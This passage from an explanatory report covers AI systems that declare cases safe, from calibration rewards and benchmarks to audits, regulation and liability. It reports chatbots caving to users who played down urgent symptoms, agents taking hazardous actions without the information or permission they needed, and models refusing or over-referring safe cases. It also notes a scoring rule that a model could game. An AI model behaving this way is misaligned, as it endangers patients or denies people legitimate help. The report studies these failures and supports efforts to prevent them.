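where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an answer has a 60 percent chance of being right. A model that says it is certain earns 0.20 on average, and one that says 60 percent earns 0.36. Damani and colleagues proved that the reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states its true chance of being right.

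The researchers trained the model on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. The table compares this model with one they trained only to be correct. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

| | Rewarded for correctness only | Also rewarded for calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on similar questions | 63.0 percent | 62.1 percent |
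| Calibration error on similar questions | 37 points | 3 points |
| Accuracy on other kinds of question | 53.9 percent | 56.2 percent |
| Calibration error on other kinds of question | 46 points | 21 points |

The model became much better calibrated and lost almost no accuracy. But a calibration error of 21 points on unfamiliar questions is far too large for an all-clear, and even an error of 3 points is 30 times a clearance threshold of 0.1 percent.

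*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) found a similar drop when it used the squared-error part of this reward as a comparison for its own method. The calibration error was about 16 points on factual questions like those in training, and 33 points on maths problems. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also scoring the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

The squared error also barely penalizes mistakes at the low risks that matter for an all-clear. If a model puts the chance of danger at zero when it is 1 percent, its average score falls by only 0.01², or 0.0001. Under the all-clear score with k at 999, clearing the same case loses 9 points on average. A logarithmic score penalizes false certainty much more heavily, but Damani and colleagues show that it can't replace the squared error directly in their reward. An answer with an even chance of being right would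 then score about −0.19 on average, while the model could get 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and saying so.

### Rare dangers

A model learns little about dangers that rarely appear in its training. If it clears 1,000 cases that each carry a 0.1 percent risk, there is a 37 percent chance that none is dangerous. The model then earns full marks and learns to give all-clears more readily. If three are dangerous, it loses nearly 3,000 points and may become far too cautious.

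Developers can get a steadier training signal by adding more dangerous cases and reducing the penalty for a false all-clear to match. If danger is present in 1 percent of real cases but half of the training cases, the odds of danger in training are 99 times the real odds. Dividing the penalty by 99, from 999 to about 10, corrects for this, so the model learns to clear the same cases it would have with the real mix but has many more examples of danger to learn from. If developers leave the penalty at 999, the model will withhold all-clears from many people who are safe. The adjustment assumes that the added cases resemble the dangers people face, which is hard to ensure if developers have to invent them.

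A reviewer of the ChatGPT Health study suggested that the chatbot did badly on extreme cases because they were rare in its training data, and Ramaswamy and colleagues agreed this was plausible. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* raises the same possibility. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the chatbot recognised a torn aorta every time and missed most of the asthma attacks, which are far more common. The patient with the torn aorta had sudden, tearing chest pain, while the asthma patient could still speak in full sentences. Adding textbook emergencies to the training data would therefore probably help less than adding cases where a dangerous condition still looks mild.

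### Asking before refusing

If a model lacks a fact that would settle the matter, it should ask for it before refusing to answer. Suppose a symptom carries a 1 percent risk and k is 199, which makes the clearance threshold 0.5 percent. Without more information, the model should withhold the all-clear and score 0. Now suppose the model can ask whether the person has a certain warning sign. The 10 percent of people who have it face a 9.1 percent risk, and the other 90 percent face a 0.1 percent risk. After asking, the model can clear the second group for an average of 0.8 points each. Asking therefore raises the expected score by 0.72 points per person, so the model should ask unless the harm from the delay outweighs that gain.

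CARE-Bench tests whether models ask for more information before giving medical advice. Hua and colleagues rebuilt 500 cases from medical conversations and revealed each patient's information in stages. The right response at each stage was one of four options, which were to ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend a non-urgent visit to a doctor or recommend urgent care. They tested 11 models at 269 stages. When the right response was to ask for more information, the models did so only 19 percent of the time. A short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on what to do raised that to 33.5 percent. The most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent visit to a doctor too soon.

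Even with the instruction, models with few misses tended to send many people to a doctor needlessly or too early.

| Model | Did not recommend a doctor when the patient needed one | Recommended a doctor needlessly or too early | Did not recommend urgent care when the patient needed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.5 percent | 56.9 percent | 9.8 percent |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.8 percent | 35.0 percent | 23.5 percent |
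| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 26.0 percent | 44.7 percent | 56.9 percent |
| Gemini Pro | 63.7 percent | 14.6 percent | 37.3 percent |

The misses in this table include unnecessary questions as well as false all-clears, so the figures overstate how often the models told someone in danger not to worry. GPT-5.5 also helped write the cases and classified every model's answers, though two human reviewers checked a sample of its classifications, and one agreed with 95 percent of them and the other with 85 percent.

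*PatientAgentBench* (2026) similarly found that even weak models reliably escalated clear emergencies, but a model could question one patient thoroughly and act too soon with the next. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed only 36 percent of the triage tests, although it did well on the benchmark's other safety measures.

If a test allows a model only one reply, the model can't benefit from asking a good question, because nobody answers it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend scripting a patient's replies, so that the model can ask its questions before anyone scores its advice.

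### Agents that act

An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with software tools, can do harm without anyone first reading an all-clear. If it deletes a database because it assumes a backup exists, it has in effect cleared its own action. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested whether agents stop in such cases. They gave seven models 120 hazardous tasks that were missing some information, confirmation or permission, and 24 safe tasks that supplied it. The tasks involved staff records and computer servers, so the study tested whether the models hold back, but not what they know about physical danger.

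The safe tasks served to identify agents that refuse everything. The first figure in each table cell is the share of hazardous actions the agent blocked, and the second is the share of safe tasks it completed.

| Model | No instruction to pause | Written instruction to pause | Checks outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53 / 79 percent | 83 / 4 percent | 90 / 92 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62 / 29 percent | 76 / 8 percent | 90 / 79 percent |
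| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80 / 46 percent | 82 / 63 percent | 91 / 92 percent |

A written instruction made GPT-4o much safer on hazardous tasks, but it then completed only 1 of the 24 safe tasks. Testing only hazardous tasks would have made the instruction look successful.

The checks outside the model did best. Before each action, a separate program confirmed that the required information was present and checked the state of the system, and a second model judged whether the user had given permission. If a check failed, the agent had to ask for what was missing, try one limited test or hand the task to a person. This was a small simulation that the researchers designed themselves, but it suggests that developers needn't rely on training alone. A similar program could require a recent gas reading before a chatbot tells someone to re-enter a building.

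### Users who press for reassurance

A model that withholds an all-clear at first may still give one when the user argues. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra et al., 2026) tested three health chatbots on WhatsApp: one for lung patients in India, one for hearing problems in South Africa and one for women with diabetes in Kenya. Each ran with MedGemma, a medical model, and with either ChatGPT or Claude. Another AI model played the users in several languages over more than 5,000 conversation turns.

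The chatbots recognised emergencies in the first few turns, then backed down when the simulated user played the symptoms down without adding new facts. When one pregnant user reported that her baby was moving less at 32 weeks and suggested that babies sleep a lot, the chatbot agreed that this "can be normal". Another chatbot agreed that a mother could wait until morning to take her child to a clinic, although the child had an ear infection and had developed a bad headache and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of meningitis.

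Some of the researchers work for UserTrace, the company behind the testing method, and the users were simulated. Local experts checked that the simulated users resembled real ones, but Bean and colleagues found that simulated users poorly predicted how real people fared with chatbots. The simulations show that chatbots can give in under pressure, but not how often they do so with real patients.

A user's wish for good news is little evidence about the danger. If people are as likely to say "it's probably nothing" when they are ill as when they are well, hearing it should leave the estimated risk unchanged. Developers can train a model not to give an all-clear just because the user wants one, using conversations in which the user keeps insisting that nothing is wrong and scoring the model's last answer. The training would also need conversations in which the user supplies a fact that does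 lower the risk, such as a normal blood sugar reading. Otherwise, the model could score well by never revising its answer, and it would keep sending people to hospital after the danger had been ruled out.

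## How all-clears are audited and who answers for them

Even a carefully trained and tested system will issue some false all-clears in use, and most of them stay hidden unless someone looks for them. Auditors can re-examine a sample of cleared cases, plant known dangers among the real cases, follow cleared cases to see what happened later, or rerun a fixed set of test cases whenever the system changes. Each method misses errors that another can find, so a hospital or airport that lets AI clear cases alone needs more than one.

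### Re-examining a random sample

Suppose a system gives 100,000 all-clears a year, and auditors re-examine 2,000 of them chosen at random. If 0.25 percent of the all-clears are false, or 250 a year, the auditors should find about 5. The chance that they find none is 0.9975²⁰⁰⁰, or 0.7 percent, so a clean audit is strong evidence against a rate that high. If only 0.05 percent are false, or 50 a year, the auditors should find about one, with a 37 percent chance of finding none.

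The estimate is rough. If auditors find 5 false all-clears, they can be 95 percent confident only that the year's total was between 80 and 580. They may also be slow to notice a change in the rate. Checks spread evenly over the year come to about 167 a month. If a fault raised the rate of false all-clears from 0.05 to 0.25 percent, there would be a two-in-three chance that the next month's checks found none.

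These figures assume that the auditors recognise every danger in the cases they check. If they look at the same image as the software and catch only half of what it missed, they will find two or three false all-clears instead of five. People also search less carefully when they expect to find nothing, so auditors should receive the cleared cases unlabelled and mixed with flagged ones. Where practical, it is better to gather new evidence, such as an ultrasound of the patient or a hand search of the bag.

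### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

If a system's risk scores are at all accurate, its false all-clears will be most common just below the clearance threshold. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 cleared cases lie close to the threshold and include 200 of the 250 false all-clears, leaving 50 among the other 90,000 cases.

| | 2,000 checks at random | 1,000 checks in each group |
|---|---|---|
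| Checks near the threshold | 200 | 1,000 |
| Checks elsewhere | 1,800 | 1,000 |
| False all-clears found, on average | 5 | about 21 |
| Typical error in the estimated yearly total | 110 | 80 |

With the same number of checks, the auditors find four times as many errors to learn from and estimate the total more precisely. But they have to weight the results. They checked 1 in 10 of the cases near the threshold, so each false all-clear they found there counts as 10. They checked 1 in 90 of the other cases, so each false all-clear they found among those counts as 90. On average, the weighted total is 250, the true number. Without the weights, the auditors would estimate more than 1,000 false all-clears a year from 21 errors in 2,000 checks.

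Auditors should check confident clearances as well as cases near the threshold. The Dutch mammography program rated one woman's cancer low-risk with high certainty, and auditors who skipped confident clearances would miss cases like hers. An intruder or smuggler would also prefer to hide where nobody checks.

### Planting known dangers

Airports have long tested their screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of 1 to 4 percent of bags. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 screeners took over four years at one European airport.

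One study measured how many test images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. It used reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners instead of luck. A reliability of 0.7, enough for a first impression, took about 125 images per screener on average. A score that has consequences for someone, such as compulsory retraining, should have a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 214 images, and ideally above 0.9, which took 481. The average screener saw only 345 images in six months, too few to reach 0.9.

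They also compared the scores with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with better scores did better in the covert tests. But they found only 79 percent of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the projected ones. An earlier study had found that about a third of projected images look unrealistic, and some screeners recognise them as fakes. An airport can therefore use the scores to compare screeners, but a score of 90 percent doesn't mean a screener would find 90 percent of real weapons.

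Planted images could test software much faster than they test people, because every lane uses the same program and the results can be pooled. The airport in the study projected about 820 images a day, but its library for each type of X-ray machine held only about 1,000, which showed some 250 items from four angles each. A program that recognises a particular gun today will probably recognise it tomorrow, so most of the 820 daily tests would soon add little. Software might also learn to spot the traces that projection leaves in an image, and then it would do well on planted guns and badly on real ones.

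As with DARPA's planted software flaws, the results cover only dangers that the organisers thought of. They also can't give the false omission rate, because the organisers decide how many dangers to plant. Planting may even produce false all-clears. When a screener reports a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether it was projected. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who meet threats only as projections may take "no projected item" to mean that the bag is safe. They recommend keeping the covert tests for this reason and because they also cover hand searches and pat-downs.

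### Following cleared cases

Breast-screening programmes can match the women they cleared against cancer registries and count interval cancers, which are those found between screening rounds. This method covers every clearance and can reveal tumours that both the software and the auditors missed. Suppose 100 of 100,000 cleared women would normally have an interval cancer, and a software fault adds 40 more. Such a count typically varies by about 10 by chance, so a total of 140 would be well outside the normal range. Re-examining 2,000 randomly chosen scans would find, on average, fewer than one of the extra 40.

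Where women attend screening every two years, counting the cancers found after an all-clear takes two years, and a program that clears 100,000 women a year would clear another 200,000 in that time. Radiologists also have to reread the old scans to separate real misses from tumours that started growing after the exam. These scans should preferably be mixed with scans of healthy women, because a tumour is much easier to see when the radiologist knows it is there.

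The method fails altogether where a missed danger never comes to light, such as a forgotten knife that stays in a passenger's bag.

### Rerunning a fixed test set

A hospital can keep a private set of scans from its own machines, with known diagnoses, and test each new version of the software on them before using it to clear patients. The old and new versions are tested on the same scans, so any change in the verdicts comes from the update. The hospital should also run the test on a schedule, because it may not know about every update. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that applications often depend on models that an outside company can change without notice.

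A test set is quick to run but can miss problems. If it contains 300 cancers and an update makes the program worse at recognising a type that makes up 1 percent of them, only about three scans will be affected. The test set also can't reveal a change in the patients or the scanner. If the company obtains the scans, it can tune the software to them, which will make the results look better than they should.

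### Auditing refusals

A system that never clears anything gives no false all-clears, so it would get a perfect score in an audit that checks only clearances. The table compares two versions of a program with a program that clears nothing. It uses the penalties from the Chow's rule example, 10,000 for a false all-clear and 10 for passing a case to a reviewer, and assumes the reviewer makes no mistakes.

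| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Clears nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases cleared, out of 100,000 | 60,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| False all-clears | 30 | 4 | 0 |
| False omission rate | 0.05 percent | 0.02 percent | – |
| Cost of false all-clears | 300,000 | 40,000 | 0 |
| Cost of passing on the rest | 400,000 | 800,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Total cost | 700,000 | 840,000 | 1,000,000 |

Version 2 has the better false omission rate, yet it does more harm overall because it passes on so many more cases.

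Auditors should group refused cases by the system's risk estimate and count how many in each group were dangerous. If the true rate of danger in a group is below the clearance threshold, the system should have been clearing those cases. A single safe outcome doesn't show that a refusal was wrong. With a threshold of 0.1 percent, a system is right to refuse a case with a 1 percent risk, although 99 of every 100 such cases will be safe. The outcomes of refused cases are often easy to collect, since those cases go to a person or a further test anyway.

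### When to suspend clearance

An organisation should decide in advance what result will stop the system from issuing all-clears on its own. Otherwise, people who benefit from the time it saves will be tempted to explain away each bad result. For example, a hospital might accept a false omission rate of 0.05 percent, aim to stop a system whose rate has reached 0.25 percent, and check 2,000 random clearances a year.

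| Suspend if the audit finds at least | Chance of suspending at 0.05 percent | Chance of suspending at 0.25 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 false all-clear | 63 percent | 99 percent |
| 2 | 26 percent | 96 percent |
| 3 | 8 percent | 88 percent |
| 4 | 2 percent | 74 percent |

A hospital with plenty of radiologists might choose two, while one where a suspension would leave patients waiting weeks for a diagnosis might choose three or pay for more checks.

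The hospital has accepted a rate of 0.05 percent, or 50 false all-clears a year, so one more death is not in itself evidence that the software has got worse. People will probably demand a suspension anyway, and they would be right if the case revealed a fault that endangers others, such as a new scanner whose images the program can't interpret. The hospital should also stop using the software for all-clears immediately if it fails a test set or is updated without notice, since waiting for the yearly count would expose thousands of people to a possible fault.

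Suspending a faulty system works only if someone can take over its work. A clinic that has let its radiologists go can't send them 8,000 extra scans a month, so it needs radiologists in reserve, or a stricter threshold so that the system still clears some scans, but fewer. It also has to recheck people the system has already cleared, starting with those closest to the threshold. Airports suspend staff in a similar way. Buser and colleagues report that screeners who score too low on projected images often have to retrain and recertify before they return to the X-ray machine.

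### Permission to clear alone in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides what medical software a company may sell and for what use. Most radiology AI reaches the market through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which a company shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

In October 2025 the consultancy Rubrum Advising petitioned the FDA on behalf of the software company Harrison.ai to let some products launch without a new application. The FDA published a notice of the petition that December and asked for comments. As Carey explains in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, the proposal would have let a company that already had a clearance for certain kinds of software launch related products this way, provided it monitored them after sale.

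On 1 April 2026, the FDA rejected arguments for exempting radiology AI from 510(k) review. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency saw no reason to assume that a company with one cleared product would test the next one properly. Over several years, it had put on hold every application it eventually cleared for one type of software, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of those companies already had a product on the market.

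The petition had also argued that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software unsafe. The FDA replied that people may not learn whether the software and the radiologist were right about a patient's condition until a misdiagnosis has caused harm. Monitoring after sale is therefore a poor substitute for testing before it. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, from Becker's Hospital Review, lists the limits of such monitoring among the agency's reasons.

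The petition covered software that assists radiologists, so the refusal doesn't settle when a program may clear scans without a radiologist. But the agency's argument is even stronger in that case, because no radiologist would be looking at the scan to catch a mistake. For updates, the FDA pointed companies to predetermined change control plans, in which it approves specified future changes in advance. Harrison.ai replied in *Closing the AI innovation gap* that it had never meant to reduce safeguards, and that American patients are worse off for having fewer AI tools than patients elsewhere.

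### Permission to clear alone in Europe

To sell diagnostic software in the European Union, a company generally needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has designated to assess products. Each certificate covers a stated purpose. ChestLink and Vara have certificates for clearing scans without a doctor, but national law or a hospital's insurer may still require a doctor's signature.

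The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many safety components of regulated products. Their developers will have to manage risks, keep technical records, state how accurate the system is and design it so that people can oversee and override it. The oversight requirement does not mean that a person must check every all-clear. Organisations that use a high-risk system will have to monitor it, and suspend it and alert the authorities if they have reason to think it has become dangerous. They must also keep its logs for a suitable period of at least six months. Six months would be far too short for mammograms, because an auditor tracing an interval cancer back to the program's all-clear may need records from two years earlier.

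None of these duties applies yet, because an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

| Kind of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed areas, including critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

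The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated that month.

The amendment also narrowed the term "safety component". Under the European Union regulation, the term should cover only AI that could harm people's health and safety or damage property. White & Case add that software that merely assists users will not automatically count if its failure creates no such risk. A program that only raises alarms can still hurt users if it fails and they take its silence as an all-clear. Its classification should therefore depend on how people use it, even if its developer argues that it merely assists.

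EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the AI Act's technical duties for high-risk systems will not apply directly to machinery. A program that lets an industrial robot restart because it detects nobody nearby is giving an all-clear, and its requirements will have to come from machinery law.

### How jurors judge a radiologist who contradicts an AI

Regulators decide whether an AI system may be sold, but fear of a lawsuit may do more to shape how a radiologist uses it. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues asked members of the public to act as jurors in hypothetical cases in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the study's design, and AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share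 of jurors who sided against the radiologist.

| What jurors learned about the AI | Brain bleed (652 jurors) | Lung cancer (682 jurors) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3 percent | 65.2 percent |
| AI also missed it | 50.0 percent | 63.5 percent |
| AI also missed it, and 1 percent of its all-clears are false | 34.0 percent | 56.4 percent |
| AI found it | 72.9 percent | 78.7 percent |
| AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8 percent | 73.1 percent |

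Jurors judged a radiologist who dismissed a correct alarm much more harshly than one who had worked without AI. Learning the AI's error rate made them more lenient, though the effect was weaker for lung cancer.

In a second experiment, published in March 2026, 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who had dismissed a correct AI alarm about a brain bleed. If the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the alarm, 74.7 percent sided with the patient, compared with 52.9 percent if the radiologist had read it both before and after the alarm. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* notes that the lower figure is close to the 56.3 percent for a radiologist without AI. Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result therefore seems to help radiologists in court, and it may also protect against automation bias. It takes more time, and Bernstein said in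 AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that each practice has to weigh the extra time against the legal risk.

In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird says radiologists have a reason to follow the AI, because if they disagree with it and turn out to be wrong, that will be used against them. As a result, patients experience anxiety and undergo unnecessary tests.

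Legal liability gives radiologists more reason to follow an AI's alarms than to question its all-clears. A radiologist who follows every alarm gives fewer false all-clears but raises more false alarms. When the AI finds nothing, a radiologist who agrees with it and misses a cancer is no worse off in front of a jury than one who had no AI, and may be better off if the defense lawyers can cite a low error rate for the AI. The law therefore gives radiologists little extra reason to search hard in the scans the AI has cleared, which include the cancers it missed. A hospital that wants its reviewers to find those cancers has to reward them directly for doing so, for instance by planting missed cancers among the cleared scans and measuring how many the reviewers catch.

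People other than jurors also judge this way. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked American and German laypeople, and German physicians, who advise courts in such cases, to judge the doctor of a cancer patient harmed by her chemotherapy dose. All three groups thought a doctor who gave the standard dose on an AI's advice was more reasonable than one who rejected that advice and gave a nonstandard dose. That could reflect respect for standard care, but Americans and German physicians also judged the nonstandard dose more reasonable when the AI had recommended it than when the doctor chose it against the AI's advice. German laypeople made no significant distinction.

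These were all written scenarios, and none covered a scan that no person had read. Most real malpractice cases settle out of court.

### Who should be liable

The case for holding the developer liable is that only the developer knows how the system was built and can correct a flaw everywhere at once. Suing radiologists at 100 hospitals will not fix a program that gives the same false all-clear in all of them. But the developer may not control a hospital's scanner or who uses the program. It can also be hard to prove what went wrong inside a system that nobody can fully explain, as *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* discusses. In 2020, *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* observed that courts had seemed reluctant to hold developers liable in health care. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the juror experiments, told AJMC (2026) that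 he expects software companies to become better able to shield themselves.

The hospital, airport or city that deploys the system chooses where to use it, often sets the threshold for an all-clear, and is the only party that can audit the local results. Making this deployer liable would give it a reason to pay for those audits. But the deployer can't inspect the training data, and a small clinic may lack the cases and statisticians to test the system it buys.

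Holding the signer liable keeps responsibility clear and encourages care. This is fair if the signer has the time and evidence to reach an independent judgment. It is hard to defend when a radiologist signs hundreds of reports that the software has already issued, because the signature then shifts blame to the radiologist without adding a check. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey of radiologists in which 41 percent expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for harm from an AI system, and another 41 percent favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

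A workable rule would place liability on whoever could have prevented the error. The developer should be liable if the program misses the same kind of tumour at every site. The hospital should be liable if it ignored a failed audit or used the program on patients it was never tested on, and a radiologist should be liable for dismissing an obvious alarm without looking. To apply the rule, a court needs records of the software version, the threshold, the image and who saw it. The court also has to determine whether the person harmed relied on the all-clear, as the appeal judges did for each victim at L'Aquila.

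Some false all-clears will be nobody's fault. A system that works as promised, with a false omission rate of 0.05 percent, still wrongly clears 50 people in every 100,000 it clears. The EU's revised product liability directive, which covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, lets injured people claim without proving negligence. They still have to show the product was defective, and a court may decide that one miss within a program's published error rate doesn't prove a defect. A compensation fund would avoid that argument. A charge of 10 euros per clearance would raise a million euros from 100,000 clearances, or 20,000 euros for each of the 50 people. If the charge rose with the number of misses, the organisation paying it would have a reason to find them.
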